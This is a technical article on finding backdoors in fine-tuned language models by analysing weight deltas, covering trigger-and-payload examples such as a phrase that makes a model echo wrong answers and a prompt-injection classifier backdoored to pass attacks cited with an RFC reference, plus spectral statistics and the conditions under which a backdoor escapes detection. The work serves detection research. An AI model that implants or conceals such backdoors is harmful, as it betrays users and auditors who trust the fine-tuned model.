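# Spectral and low-rank signatures of backdoors in fine-tuned language model weights

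## The question and the background it needs

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour that training implants and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger; otherwise the model behaves normally. Most people who build on open language models take a public base model and fine-tune it, which means they continue its training on a smaller dataset of their own. Many then publish the result. Fine-tuning can introduce a backdoor. If the base and fine-tuned models are both public, anyone can subtract the base model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) from the fine-tuned model's weights to see exactly what fine-tuning changed. The question is whether a backdoor leaves a mark in that difference that ordinary fine-tuning does not.

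Suppose an auditor has downloaded a fine-tuned model and its base and has to decide whether the fine-tune is safe to deploy. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) makes the usual assumptions that the auditor has both sets of weights but doesn't know the trigger or the behaviour it activates, and has no access to the training data. Developers often release the weights of fine-tuned models without the training data. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) counted more than 3,000 fine-tunes of Llama-2 7B and more than 1,000 of Qwen 2.5 7B, two open models with about seven billion weights each, on the public model hub Hugging Face in July 2025.

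Some methods need more than the two sets of weights. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, also gives the auditor about five clean fine-tunes of the same base, and forbids running the suspect model. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, calibrate their detector on 400 clean and 100 poisoned fine-tunes of each base. An auditor with one suspicious download can probably train five clean fine-tunes of a small model. A labelled collection of a hundred backdoored ones is much harder to get, and it presumably helps only if the unknown backdoor resembles those in the collection.

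### A backdoor, worked through

As an example, Khilar fine-tuned a small model to answer questions about capital cities and ignore wrong suggestions from the user. If a user asks for the capital of Peru and says they think it is Quito, the model should answer Lima. In one eighth of the training examples, Khilar put the phrase "Quartz ledger:" before the question and changed the target answer to match the user's suggestion, right or wrong. After training, the model answers Lima to the Peru question, but answers Quito when the phrase comes first.

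The phrase is the trigger, and the behaviour it switches on, agreeing with a wrong suggestion, is the payload. The poison rate is the share of training examples that carry both, here one eighth. Khilar then tests the model on 96 prompts with the trigger and 96 without. The attack success rate is the share of triggered prompts on which the payload appears, and it is close to 1 for a working backdoor. Accuracy on the untriggered prompts stays at about 0.88, the same as it would be without the backdoor, so an ordinary test of the model doesn't reveal the backdoor.

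There is no realistic chance of guessing the trigger phrase. The model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 49,152, and "Quartz ledger:" is four tokens long, so it is one of roughly 6 × 10¹⁸ possible four-token strings. A trigger also doesn't have to be a specific string. Petrowitsch and colleagues built a model whose answers turn to whales whenever the prompt is about classical music.

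The payloads above are harmless because researchers chose them to be easy to score. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) chose a more practical case, a classifier that developers might download to catch prompt injections (inputs written to hijack an application built on a language model). The backdoored classifier labels an attack as benign when the words "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" come before it.

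Training on poisoned examples creates all of these backdoors, and the hypothesis is about backdoors of this kind. Khilar reviews cryptographic results showing that, for certain kinds of network, someone who constructs the weights directly can hide a backdoor from every efficient audit.

### What a fine-tune changes

A language model consists largely of matrices, and each matrix turns one vector of numbers into another. Take one matrix W in the base and the same matrix in the fine-tuned model. Their difference is the weight delta:

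ΔW = W(fine-tuned) − W(base)

If the original and fine-tuned versions of a weight matrix receive the same input vector a, their outputs differ by exactly ΔW·a, which is why Zhong and Raghunathan treat the delta ΔW as a description of new behaviour. In the running model, the input to a late layer has usually changed too, because fine-tuning also changed earlier layers, so each delta accounts for only its own matrix's part of the difference.

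Full fine-tuning can change every weight, and the developer publishes a complete new model. Much of what is shared on hubs is more compact. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposed keeping each original matrix fixed and learning only its change, written as a product of two thin matrices, ΔW = BA. If the original matrix is d × k, then B is d × r and A is r × k, where r is a small number the developer picks in advance. (LoRA also multiplies the product by a constant, which can be absorbed into BA.) B starts at zero, so ΔW is zero when training begins. A 1,536 × 1,536 matrix has about 2.4 million entries, while the two factors of its change have about 49,000 in total at r = 16. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, LoRA with r = 4 cut the file for one task from 350 GB to 35 MB. This small file is called a LoRA adapter, and users combine it with their own copy of the base model. If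 the developer publishes the merged weights instead, subtracting the base weights recovers BA, up to rounding.

The number r caps the rank of the delta, the number of independent directions in which it can act. A LoRA delta therefore has low rank whatever the training data contained, so low rank in an adapter is not evidence of a backdoor. Even without this cap, a few strong directions may be normal. Hu and colleagues designed LoRA around the hypothesis that the weight changes that adapt a model to a task have low "intrinsic rank".

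The delta reflects the whole fine-tune, which is mostly the ordinary task, so an unusual feature in it could come from the task, the learning rate, the random seed or an odd phrase in the training text. To rule out the odd phrase as the cause, Petrowitsch and colleagues train a same-prompt control for each backdoor. This is a clean model trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. A feature that appears in both models' deltas cannot be the mark of the backdoor. Few of the experiments have a control this strict.

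### Readers, writers and singular directions

At every position in the text, a language model carries a vector, called the residual stream, through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from that vector and adds the result back. It does this in two parts, attention, which brings in information from other positions, and an MLP, which transforms the vector at each position separately. Petrowitsch and colleagues call the matrices that take their input from the residual stream "readers" and the matrices that add their output to it "writers". In the usual design, the readers are attention's query, key and value matrices and the MLP's gate and up matrices. The writers are attention's output matrix and the MLP's down matrix. Lelle's adapters for a 28-layer model change all seven matrices in every layer, so one fine-tune produces 196 weight deltas, 140 in readers and 56 in writers.

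To see what is inside any one of them, nearly all of this work uses the singular value decomposition, a standard result of linear algebra by which any matrix splits into a sum of simple pieces:

ΔW = Σ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ

Each piece has an input pattern vᵢ, a direction uᵢ that it writes, and a gain σᵢ, the singular value. The patterns all have length one and are at right angles to each other, as are the written directions, and by convention the gains run from largest to smallest. Feed in a vector m and the matrix adds

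ΔW·m = Σ σᵢ(vᵢ·m)uᵢ

to what the base would have produced. In words: measure how well the input matches each pattern, multiply by the gain, and write that much of the corresponding direction. A LoRA delta has at most r pieces with a gain above zero. The list of gains is the spectrum of the matrix, which is where the word "spectral" comes from.

How an auditor can use the pieces depends on whether they come from a reader or a writer. For a writer, the directions u lie in the residual stream and describe what the fine-tuned model newly adds there, so a payload should appear among them. For a reader, the input patterns v lie in the residual stream instead. They describe what the fine-tuned model newly responds to, so they are the natural place to look for a trigger.

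### Where the idea comes from

The phrase "spectral signature" was applied to image classifiers before it was applied to language model weights. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) studied classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes. In one attack, they changed a single pixel in pictures of planes and labelled them as birds. As few as 250 of these pictures, alongside 5,000 correctly labelled birds, were enough to make the trained network misclassify about nine in ten test images with the altered pixel.

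The defence takes every training picture with a given label, records the network's vector for it at a late layer, subtracts the average vector, and finds the direction along which the vectors vary most. Poisoned pictures tend to lie far out along this direction, so the defender deletes the pictures furthest out and retrains. With the marked planes among the pictures labelled as birds, the largest singular value of the set of vectors rose by 35 per cent and the second largest by 8 per cent. The lengths of the vectors alone would not have been enough to identify the poisoned pictures, because they overlapped substantially with those of clean pictures.

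Tran and colleagues also prove a guarantee under a fairly demanding condition. The squared distance between the average clean vector and the average poisoned vector must be at least 6s²/ε, where ε is the poisoned share and s² bounds the variance of either group in any direction. At a poisoned share of 5 per cent, the two averages must be at least about 11s apart.

None of this carries over directly to weight deltas. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) uses a matrix with one row per training example, and the matrix's top singular direction picks out examples. A weight delta contains no examples, so the paper's guarantee, which concerns two populations of them, doesn't apply. The method also needs the poisoned training set, which the auditor of a downloaded fine-tune lacks. Later researchers borrowed the expectation of a spectral signature. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues cite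 the 2018 paper when they propose that a backdoor concentrates the spectrum of a LoRA delta. In the reviews of the 2018 paper on NeurIPS's site, a referee complained that nobody had checked whether harmless outliers would fool the algorithm. The same objection applies to weight deltas, where the harmless outlier is a clean fine-tune with an unusual task or training recipe.

### Five claims in one hypothesis

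"A backdoor leaves a spectral mark in the weights" runs together at least five claims, and each can hold or fail without the others:

- size: a fine-tune that implants a backdoor changes the weights more than a clean one does
- concentration: more of its change gathers in a few singular directions
- isolation: one singular direction carries the backdoor more or less alone, apart from the directions that serve the ordinary task
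- location: the change sits in particular layers, or in particular kinds of matrix
- legibility: someone can translate some of the directions into words, and the words point to the trigger or the payload

A delta can be larger without being more concentrated. Doubling it, for example, doubles every gain but leaves the proportions between them unchanged. A direction can also be isolated without being dominant. In one poisoned model that Zhong and Raghunathan examined, the direction that revealed the trigger was the twelfth strongest in its matrix. Legibility can mislead, because a clean model also learns to detect the trigger if it appeared many times in the training data.

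To test the size claim, for example, a researcher trains some clean and some backdoored models, computes one number for each delta, and checks how well that number separates the two groups. A detector flags models whose number crosses a threshold, and its false positive rate is the share of clean models it flags. On a hub with 100,000 clean adapters, a false positive rate of 1 per cent means 1,000 false alarms. The AUC, which doesn't require choosing a threshold, is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. Both measures are coarse when the groups are small. Lelle's main comparison has 30 poisoned adapters and 4 clean ones, which makes 120 pairs. One pair in the wrong order changes the AUC by 0.008, while one flagged clean adapter makes the false positive rate 25 per cent.

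The published experiments disagree on these claims. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that concentration separates poisoned adapters from clean ones better than size does. Lelle found nearly the reverse on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and on a 7-billion-parameter model even size did not work well. The experiments also differ on location. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues got their best separation in late layers, whereas Khilar recovers triggers from early ones. Lelle saw most of the growth in MLP matrices, which Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues left out of their detector.

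Some of this may be due to what each researcher compared. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used clean adapters trained on eight different datasets. Lelle's clean and poisoned adapters were trained on the same task and differ only in the random seed and the 15 to 24 examples added to the poisoned adapters' training data. Khilar studied full fine-tunes rather than adapters. All three studies are recent preprints on small models, and nobody has yet compared their measurements on the same set of backdoors.

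## How the shape and size of a weight delta are measured

There are many ways to express the size or concentration of a delta as one number, and two of them can put the same pair of deltas in opposite orders. Most are functions of the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ σ₃ and so on, so it helps to try them on a few small made-up spectra:

- baseline: (4, 3, 2, 1)
- spiked: (8, 3, 2, 1), where the strongest direction has doubled and the others are as before
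- scaled: (4.12, 3.09, 2.06, 1.03), which is the baseline delta multiplied by 1.03

The 3 per cent figure is realistic because the changes to the MLP gate matrices were about that much larger in Lelle's poisoned adapters than in the clean ones.

### Size

The largest singular value, σ₁, is the largest factor by which the delta can stretch an input vector, so an input of length one gives an output of length at most σ₁. The output reaches that length only when the input lies along v₁, the strongest input pattern. For the three spectra, σ₁ is 4, 8 and 4.12. It doesn't measure how much the delta stretches inputs in the other directions.

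The Frobenius norm covers all of them:

‖ΔW‖_F = √(sum of all squared entries) = √(Σσᵢ²)

The two expressions are always equal, so an auditor can compute the norm from the entries without computing any singular values. The norm is 5.48 for the baseline, 8.83 for the spiked delta and 5.64 for the scaled one. A higher norm can therefore come from one direction doubling or from all directions growing slightly.

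A big matrix tends to have a bigger Frobenius norm than a small one just because it has more entries. To compare matrices of different shapes, Lelle divides by the square root of the input dimension times the output dimension:

‖ΔW‖_F / √(d_in × d_out)

Dividing a delta's Frobenius norm by the square root of its number of entries gives the root-mean-square change per weight. For example, if a 1,536 × 1,536 delta has a norm of 0.25, the typical weight has changed by about 0.00016.

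All of these measures double when the delta doubles, whatever the cause. For a LoRA adapter, they depend on the constant that multiplies BA, which is a separate setting from the published B and A. An auditor who leaves out this constant gets the wrong size for the delta but the right shape.

### Concentration

The leading share is the largest singular value divided by the sum of all of them:

leading share = σ₁ / Σσᵢ

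It is 0.40 for both the baseline and the scaled delta, and 0.57 for the spiked one. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues call this quantity energy concentration, which is slightly confusing because "energy" usually refers to squared singular values. With squared values, the baseline's share would be 0.53 and the spiked delta's 0.82.

The leading share doesn't depend on how the remaining directions divide what is left. Spectral entropy does. Turn the singular values into proportions pᵢ = σᵢ / Σσⱼ, and then compute

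H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

The entropy H is zero if a single direction accounts for the whole delta, and ln k if k directions have equal gains. The baseline's proportions are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, which give H = 1.28. The spiked delta has H = 1.12.

An entropy of 1.28 is hard to interpret, so it is common to take the exponential, e^H, which is called the effective rank. Roy and Vetterli proposed it in *The Effective Rank* as a version of matrix rank that need not be a whole number. The baseline has an effective rank of about 3.6, meaning that its four unequal directions count for as much as 3.6 equal ones. The spiked delta has an effective rank of about 3.1. This drop is fairly small for a doubling of the top direction because entropy gives a lot of weight to the weaker directions.

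The participation ratio is another way of counting directions:

PR = 1 / Σpᵢ²

An appendix to *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) compares the participation ratio with the effective rank. For the same proportions, the participation ratio never exceeds the effective rank, and the two are equal when K values are equal and the rest are zero. The proportions can be shares of σ or of σ², so numbers from two papers are comparable only if both use the same version. With σ, the baseline has a participation ratio of 3.33 and the spiked delta 2.51. With σ², the formula becomes (Σσᵢ²)² / Σσᵢ⁴, and the values are 2.54 and 1.45. *Optimal Estimation of Schatten Norms of a rectangular Matrix* (Thépaut and Verzelen, 2021) presents both versions as members of one family of effective ranks.

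The stable rank compares the whole delta with its strongest direction:

stable rank = Σσᵢ² / σ₁²

The stable rank is 1.88 for the baseline and 1.22 for the spiked delta. Thibeault, Allard and Desrosiers (2022) explain in *The low-rank hypothesis of complex systems* that it is called stable because a small disturbance of the matrix barely changes it. In contrast, adding a tiny amount of noise to a matrix of rank one usually raises its ordinary rank to the maximum.

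| Statistic | Formula | Baseline | Spiked | Scaled | If the delta doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | σ₁ | 4 | 8 | 4.12 | doubles |
| Frobenius norm | √(Σσᵢ²) | 5.48 | 8.83 | 5.64 | doubles |
| Leading share | σ₁ / Σσᵢ | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.40 | no change |
| Spectral entropy | −Σpᵢ ln pᵢ | 1.28 | 1.12 | 1.28 | no change |
| Effective rank | e^H | 3.6 | 3.1 | 3.6 | no change |
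| Participation ratio (σ²) | (Σσᵢ²)² / Σσᵢ⁴ | 2.54 | 1.45 | 2.54 | no change |
| Stable rank | Σσᵢ² / σ₁² | 1.88 | 1.22 | 1.88 | no change |

The scaled delta has the same value as the baseline on every measure of concentration, so a detector built only on those measures would miss a backdoor that enlarges the whole update evenly. Conversely, multiplying the spiked delta by 0.62 gives a spectrum of roughly (4.96, 1.86, 1.24, 0.62). Its Frobenius norm then matches the baseline's at 5.48, but its leading share is still 0.57.

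### Entries, modules and factors

Some of the statistics in use depend on more than the singular values of one matrix. Kurtosis describes how the individual entries of ΔW are distributed. If x runs over all the entries and x̄ is their mean,

kurtosis = average of (x − x̄)⁴ / (average of (x − x̄)²)²

A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, though some software subtracts 3 so that a normal distribution scores zero. A few entries much larger than the rest raise the kurtosis, but doubling every entry in the delta does not change it.

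Two deltas can have identical spectra and very different kurtosis. For example, a 1,536 × 1,536 delta of rank one always has a leading share of 1, but its kurtosis depends on u and v. If u and v each have a single non-zero coordinate, only one weight changes, and the kurtosis is about 2.4 million, the number of entries in the matrix. If all their coordinates have the same magnitude, with plus and minus signs evenly mixed, every entry of the delta also has the same magnitude, and the kurtosis is 1, the lowest possible value.

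Kurtosis also depends on concentration. If the coordinates of the singular directions look like independent draws from a normal distribution, the kurtosis of a large delta is about 3 + 6/PR, where PR is the σ² version of the participation ratio. This would be about 5.4 for the baseline spectrum and 7.1 for the spiked one. So a high kurtosis may mean that fine-tuning changed a few weights a great deal, or only that a few directions dominate the delta. Looking at the largest entries would help to tell these apart.

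One fine-tune produces many deltas, and a detector has to combine them somehow. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues keep the numbers for each attention matrix in one chosen layer separate. Lelle summarises each statistic over all 196 adapted matrices, or modules, by its mean, maximum, minimum and standard deviation. When the statistic is the normalised Frobenius norm, the standard deviation measures the spread of norms across modules:

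spread = √(average over modules of (fⱼ − f̄)²)

Here fⱼ is the normalised norm of module j and f̄ is the average over all modules. The spread increases if training changes some modules more than others, but it also increases by 3 per cent if every norm grows by 3 per cent. Dividing the spread by f̄ would remove this dependence on overall size. Lelle has another feature that does not depend on overall size, the average norm of the attention modules divided by the average norm of the MLP modules.

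Lelle's list also includes the logarithm of ‖B‖_F / ‖A‖_F, which compares the two factors of an adapter. This ratio depends on how the weight delta is factored, not on the delta itself. Doubling every entry of B and halving every entry of A quadruples the ratio but leaves the product BA unchanged. Someone publishing a backdoored adapter could therefore set the ratio to any value without affecting the model's behaviour, and the ratio is lost once the developer merges the adapter into the base model.

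### The spectrum of an adapter

Computing the singular values of a large matrix directly is slow, and an auditor may have 196 such matrices per adapter. For a LoRA adapter, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues use a faster method that is still exact. It relies on the standard QR factorisation, which writes a tall thin matrix as the product of two matrices, Q and R. The columns of Q have length one and are at right angles to each other, and R is a small square matrix.

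Factorise B, and factorise A after swapping its rows and columns:

B = Q_B R_B and Aᵀ = Q_A R_A

Substituting these into ΔW = BA gives

ΔW = Q_B (R_B R_Aᵀ) Q_Aᵀ

The matrix in brackets, M = R_B R_Aᵀ, is only r × r. The Q matrices on either side place M inside a larger space without stretching it, so the non-zero singular values of ΔW are those of M. Finding the directions takes little extra computation. If M has a singular value σᵢ with output direction xᵢ and input pattern yᵢ, then ΔW has the same singular value with uᵢ = Q_B xᵢ and vᵢ = Q_A yᵢ.

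For a 1,536 × 1,536 delta with r = 16, the auditor decomposes a matrix with 256 entries rather than 2.4 million. The work for a d × d delta grows roughly as dr² rather than d³, which is a reduction by a factor of about 9,000 in this example. Lelle reports that computing the spread of norms for a whole rank-16 adapter takes less than a second on a single processor thread. Kurtosis is the exception because it requires the delta's individual entries, so Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues multiply B and A to compute it.

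The size of M also limits what the statistics can be. Thibeault and colleagues show that, for any matrix,

stable rank ≤ 1 / leading share ≤ effective rank ≤ rank

and the rank of an adapter's delta is at most r. With r = 16, no effective rank can exceed 16, the entropy can't exceed ln 16 = 2.77, and the leading share can't fall below 0.0625. With r = 8 the limits are 8, 2.08 and 0.125. If an auditor compared a clean rank-8 adapter with a collection of clean rank-32 ones, it could look suspiciously concentrated just because the developer chose a smaller r. Dividing the entropy by ln r puts adapters on the same scale from 0 to 1, but it doesn't follow that training fills the available directions equally well at every r. Comparing adapters of the same rank is safer, for norms as well, since Lelle found that norm cut-offs don't carry over from one rank to another. The rank is easy to look up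 in the configuration file that comes with the adapter.

### Outlier directions in a full fine-tune

Full fine-tuning has no such cap. A matrix of real numbers normally has full rank unless something constrains it, so a 1,536 × 1,536 delta will normally have 1,536 nonzero singular values. Most of them form a smooth run called the bulk. An outlier is a singular value clearly larger than those in the bulk, and its direction is called an outlier direction. For full fine-tuning, the concentration claim is that a backdoor adds an outlier.

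How strong does a direction have to be before it stands clear? Random matrix theory has an exact answer for the simplest possible bulk. Suppose that an m × n delta is the sum of pure noise and one planted direction,

ΔW = noise + θuvᵀ

where the noise entries are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s, and θ is the gain of the planted term. When the matrix is large, the noise alone has singular values up to about

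noise edge = s(√m + √n)

Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, prove that the planted term produces an outlier only if θ is above

detection threshold = s(mn)^¼

Their version has noise of variance 1/m and a shape ratio c = n/m, which put the edge at 1 + √c and the threshold at c^¼. Multiplying both by s√m gives the formulas above. Below the threshold, the largest singular value stays at the noise edge, just as it would if nothing had been planted. The strongest direction in the matrix doesn't reveal the planted one either, because the overlap between them tends to zero as the matrix grows.

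In a 1,536 × 1,536 delta the noise edge is about 78s and the threshold about 39s. A planted term can be weaker than the strongest noise direction and still separate from it, because the observed singular value combines the planted term with some of the noise. For a square matrix, let t be θ divided by the threshold. When t is above 1, the observed singular value is (t + 1/t) times the threshold, and the squared cosine of the angle between the observed and planted directions is 1 − 1/t². At t = 2 the outlier appears at about 98s, well clear of the edge, and the squared cosine is 0.75. At t = 1.1 the outlier is at 78.7s, hardly distinguishable from the edge at 78.4s, and the squared cosine is only 0.17, so the observed direction is mostly noise.

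The statistics respond very differently to such an outlier. With t = 2, the planted term raises the Frobenius norm of the delta by only 0.13 per cent. The effective rank stays at about 1,240, because one direction among 1,536 barely changes the entropy. The stable rank falls from 384 to about 246. For a full fine-tune, a normal-looking effective rank is therefore very weak evidence that there is no outlier, and it makes more sense to look at the top few singular values.

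A better statistic probably couldn't find much weaker planted terms if the auditor has no idea where to look. Thépaut and Verzelen study how to estimate the size of a hidden matrix from a single noisy copy. Even when the statistician knows that the hidden matrix has rank at most one, the worst-case error of any estimator is at least a constant times s(mn)^¼, the same scale as the detection threshold. They also argue that effective ranks built on even powers of the singular values, such as the σ² participation ratio, are easier to recover from noise than the entropy-based effective rank.

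An auditor who already has a candidate direction u can detect a weaker planted term along it. Multiplying the delta by uᵀ leaves a single row of n noisy numbers, in which the term becomes noticeable at roughly s·n^¼. For n = 1,536, this is about 6s, compared with 39s without a candidate. Testing a long list of candidates raises the threshold somewhat.

All of this assumes that the bulk is independent noise. In a real delta, most of the bulk comes from training on the ordinary task, which changes many weights in a coordinated way, so the changes are not independent. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues cite work arguing that fine-tuning updates often stay within a few stable dimensions, so a clean delta may well have outliers too. The theorem also requires the planted term to point in a direction unrelated to the noise, but a backdoor and the ordinary task are learned in the same training steps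 from the same base model, so they may share directions.

Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi also cover other kinds of bulk, for which the threshold depends on the bulk's shape, particularly how quickly its singular values thin out towards the edge. If all the bulk's singular values are equal, the threshold is zero, and any planted term separates, however weak. Putting the typical size of a real delta's entries into s(mn)^¼ could therefore give a threshold that is too high or too low. The more general theorem still requires the planted term to be unrelated to the bulk.

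A much weaker guarantee holds without any assumption about the bulk. By Weyl's inequality, which Thibeault and colleagues use for networks, adding one matrix to another can't move any singular value by more than the largest singular value of the added matrix. A rank-one backdoor is therefore certain to produce the largest singular value, with a gap below it, if its gain is more than twice the largest singular value of the rest of the delta. In the 1,536 × 1,536 example, that means a gain of about 157s, four times the threshold for independent noise. Between those two gains, whether the backdoor stands out depends on how it lines up with what the model learned from the ordinary task, which can't be calculated from s, m and n alone. An auditor would have to estimate the edge of the bulk from clean fine-tunes of the same base model, ideally ones with a similar task and training recipe.

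## Why trigger training could leave one dominant direction

How far a backdoor stands out from the rest of a weight delta depends on how training builds the delta up. Take one matrix W and one token position in the training text. The matrix reads an input vector h. Working backwards from the model's prediction, the training algorithm computes an error signal g, which gives, for each coordinate of the matrix's output, how fast the loss would rise if that coordinate increased. (The loss measures how badly the model predicts the training text.) The gradient for W, which is the same quantity for every weight, is a sum over token positions:

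gradient = Σ g hᵀ

*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) derives it in matrix form. Each term g hᵀ is an outer product, a rank-one matrix whose only input pattern is h and whose only output direction is g. Plain gradient descent subtracts a small multiple of the gradient at every step, so the finished delta is a weighted sum of the outer products from every position in every step.

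### Repeated contributions add up faster

If n positions have the same h and the same g, both of length one, their outer products add up to n·g hᵀ, which is a single direction with gain n. Unrelated vectors mostly cancel instead. The squared Frobenius norm of any such sum is

‖Σ gᵢhᵢᵀ‖²_F = Σᵢ Σⱼ (gᵢ·gⱼ)(hᵢ·hⱼ)

and for unrelated vectors the terms with i ≠ j average out to about zero. The n remaining terms each equal 1, so the norm is about √n.

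Suppose a matrix receives 10,000 contributions of norm 1 during training, and the 1 per cent that come from triggered positions are identical. Those 100 contributions add up to a norm of 100. The other 9,900, if unrelated, add up to a norm of about √9,900 ≈ 99.5, but spread over many directions. In a 1,536 × 1,536 matrix, by the noise-edge formula, the strongest of these directions has a strength of about 5, so the trigger's direction is about 20 times stronger.

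The balance depends on the amount of training as well as on the poisoned share. With a million contributions and the same 1 per cent poisoned, the norm is 10,000 for the poisoned part and 995 for the clean part. With a hundred contributions, the norms are 1 and 10. The relevant share is also measured in token positions, so it is usually smaller than the poison rate. Khilar's trigger phrase, for example, takes up only four tokens of each poisoned example.

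This arithmetic would also predict outliers from ordinary training text. By the detection threshold for independent noise, a direction in this example needs a gain of only about 2.5 to produce an outlier, so three identical contributions in 10,000 would be enough, and ordinary text repeats itself far more often than that. The result therefore depends mostly on the assumption that the other 9,900 contributions are unrelated.

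### Triggers and payloads that vary

The argument also works when triggered positions are not identical. Let c_h be the average cosine similarity between pairs of their input vectors (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular), and c_g the same for their error signals. The part that n contributions share has a gain of about n√(c_h c_g). If only one of the two vectors is the same every time, the sum still has rank one, because Σ gᵢhᵀ = (Σ gᵢ)hᵀ, but its gain grows only as √n.

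| What 100 triggered contributions share | Approximate gain of the shared direction |
|---|---|
| Same h and same g | 100 |
| c_h = c_g = 0.5 | 50 |
| c_h = c_g = 0.1 | 10 |
| Same h, unrelated g | 10 |
| Same g, unrelated h | 10 |

A backdoor in which a fixed phrase triggers a fixed reply comes close to the first row, at least in early layers, where the input vector at the end of the phrase has mixed little with the rest of the prompt. Petrowitsch and colleagues also built backdoors that should fall much lower in the table. Prompts about classical music, which trigger their whale backdoor, share some features but not a single input vector. When the payload is compliance with harmful requests, the reply differs each time.

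For some payloads, it is unclear whether training would leave one dominant direction. Khilar's model has to answer Quito for Peru and a different wrong city for another country, so the error signals differ at the output. They may still be similar in the middle layers if the model learns something like "copy the user's suggestion" there.

A little behavioural evidence suggests that models learn a shared feature of the input. Lelle found that a classifier backdoored with one RFC reference also reacted to other RFC references, but not to ISO, OWASP, CWE or NIST citations with the same structure. This is consistent with a trigger direction built from a few tokens. But the test measured only outputs, and a model could behave this way without that direction dominating any weight matrix.

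### What training does to the sum

Errors shrink as the model learns. At the output, the error on the payload's first word is 1 minus the probability the model gives that word. Once that probability reaches 0.99, another poisoned example contributes about a hundredth of what the first one did. If this happens after 20 of the 100 triggered contributions, the trigger's gain stops at a little over 20. The ordinary task may keep producing sizeable errors throughout training, because no model can predict the next word of free text perfectly. So the linear growth is temporary, and beyond some point a higher poison rate should add little to the spectrum. The backdoor's final strength then depends on how large a change is needed to switch the payload on.

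Most fine-tuning also uses Adam or a similar optimiser rather than plain gradient descent. Adam divides a running average of each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size. This rescaling can preserve a rank-one pattern. For example, dividing every entry of g hᵀ by its own magnitude gives a matrix of plus and minus ones that still has rank one. But when the trigger's gradients are mixed with ordinary ones, Adam shrinks the trigger's contribution most in the weights where the ordinary gradients are large, which can spread that contribution over more directions.

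Weight changes can remain low-rank in practice when a model is trained with Adam. In *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures*, Balzano, Ding and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned BERT, an older text-classification model, with Adam and found that the changes to each matrix stayed roughly within the same small set of directions throughout training. However, they wrote each change as a product of three matrices, which itself favours low rank.

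LoRA alters the sum in another way. Its factor A starts at random values, A₀. With B at zero, the formula that Shuttleworth and colleagues derive makes the delta after the first step proportional to

(Σ g hᵀ)A₀ᵀA₀

The error signals are unchanged, but each input vector h is replaced by A₀ᵀA₀h. With r = 16 and inputs of 1,536 coordinates, the cosine similarity between h and its replacement is about 0.1. Early in training, the payload side of an adapter should therefore be much clearer than the trigger side, although A can recover some of h once it starts to change.

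If A stayed at its random start, the trigger's gain in the example would be about 10, compared with 100 in a full fine-tune. The ordinary contributions would share 16 directions, with a gain of about 2.5 each. The trigger's gain would be less than 4 times that of the strongest ordinary direction, down from 20 times. The leading share would still be about 0.22, compared with 0.07 for a clean adapter, so a backdoor could remain easy to see in the spectrum.

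Training can spread a backdoor over a model's many matrices, but this alone doesn't hide it. If both the backdoor and the ordinary task are spread evenly over 196 matrices, their norms in each matrix fall by a factor of 14 and the ratio between them stays the same. Detection becomes harder if the backdoor is spread more evenly than the task, or if it sits in a few matrices and the auditor averages over all of them.

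### Ordinary fine-tuning repeats itself too

The same derivation applies to harmless fine-tuning. Suppose a model is fine-tuned to label film reviews "positive" or "negative", and every example ends with the same prompt words and one of the two answers. If one position in twenty is an answer, 10,000 positions contain 500 answers, 250 for each label. Early in training, these could produce directions with gains of up to 250, compared with 100 for the backdoor. The errors shrink once the model has learned the format, but the backdoor's errors also shrink once the model has learned the trigger.

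Much weaker repetition would be enough to produce a dominant direction. If the 9,900 ordinary contributions had an average cosine similarity of 0.01 in both h and g, their shared direction would have a gain of 99. Real input vectors are probably more similar than that, since a model's internal vectors tend to share a component whatever the text is about. By this argument, a backdoored delta should have a dominant direction, but a clean delta should also have one or several. A detector can therefore work only if the backdoor's direction adds noticeably to the concentration already there.

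Refusal training is perhaps the closest harmless parallel to backdoor training. Safety fine-tuning teaches a model to answer an open-ended class of requests with a narrow set of replies, much like a trigger and a payload. In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) note that replies to unsafe requests vary little, so they represent them all by a single token. They trained small models on an artificial language with safe and unsafe instructions, compared three methods of safety fine-tuning, and repeated the analysis where they could on Llama models with 500 safe and unsafe instructions. They conclude that safety fine-tuning makes a small change to the MLP weights that acts specifically on unsafe inputs. Backdoor training would make the same kind of change under the argument in this section, although a small, selective change need not be a dominant singular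 direction.

Petrowitsch and colleagues decoded the weight delta of a LoRA backdoor and found refusal words. This looked like a detection until they compared it with the same-prompt control.

#### Low rank without a backdoor

Balzano and colleagues present a theorem for a simplified network, a stack of square weight matrices with nothing nonlinear between them, which gradient descent trains to reproduce a target matrix of rank r. If each weight matrix starts as a multiple of an orthogonal matrix (one that preserves lengths and angles), training changes only 2r of its singular directions, and the other singular values stay equal to each other. In their demonstration with 30 × 30 matrices and r = 3, six of the 30 directions change. A task with two labels has a target of rank at most two, so by this count training would change at most four directions per matrix, however wide the network is.

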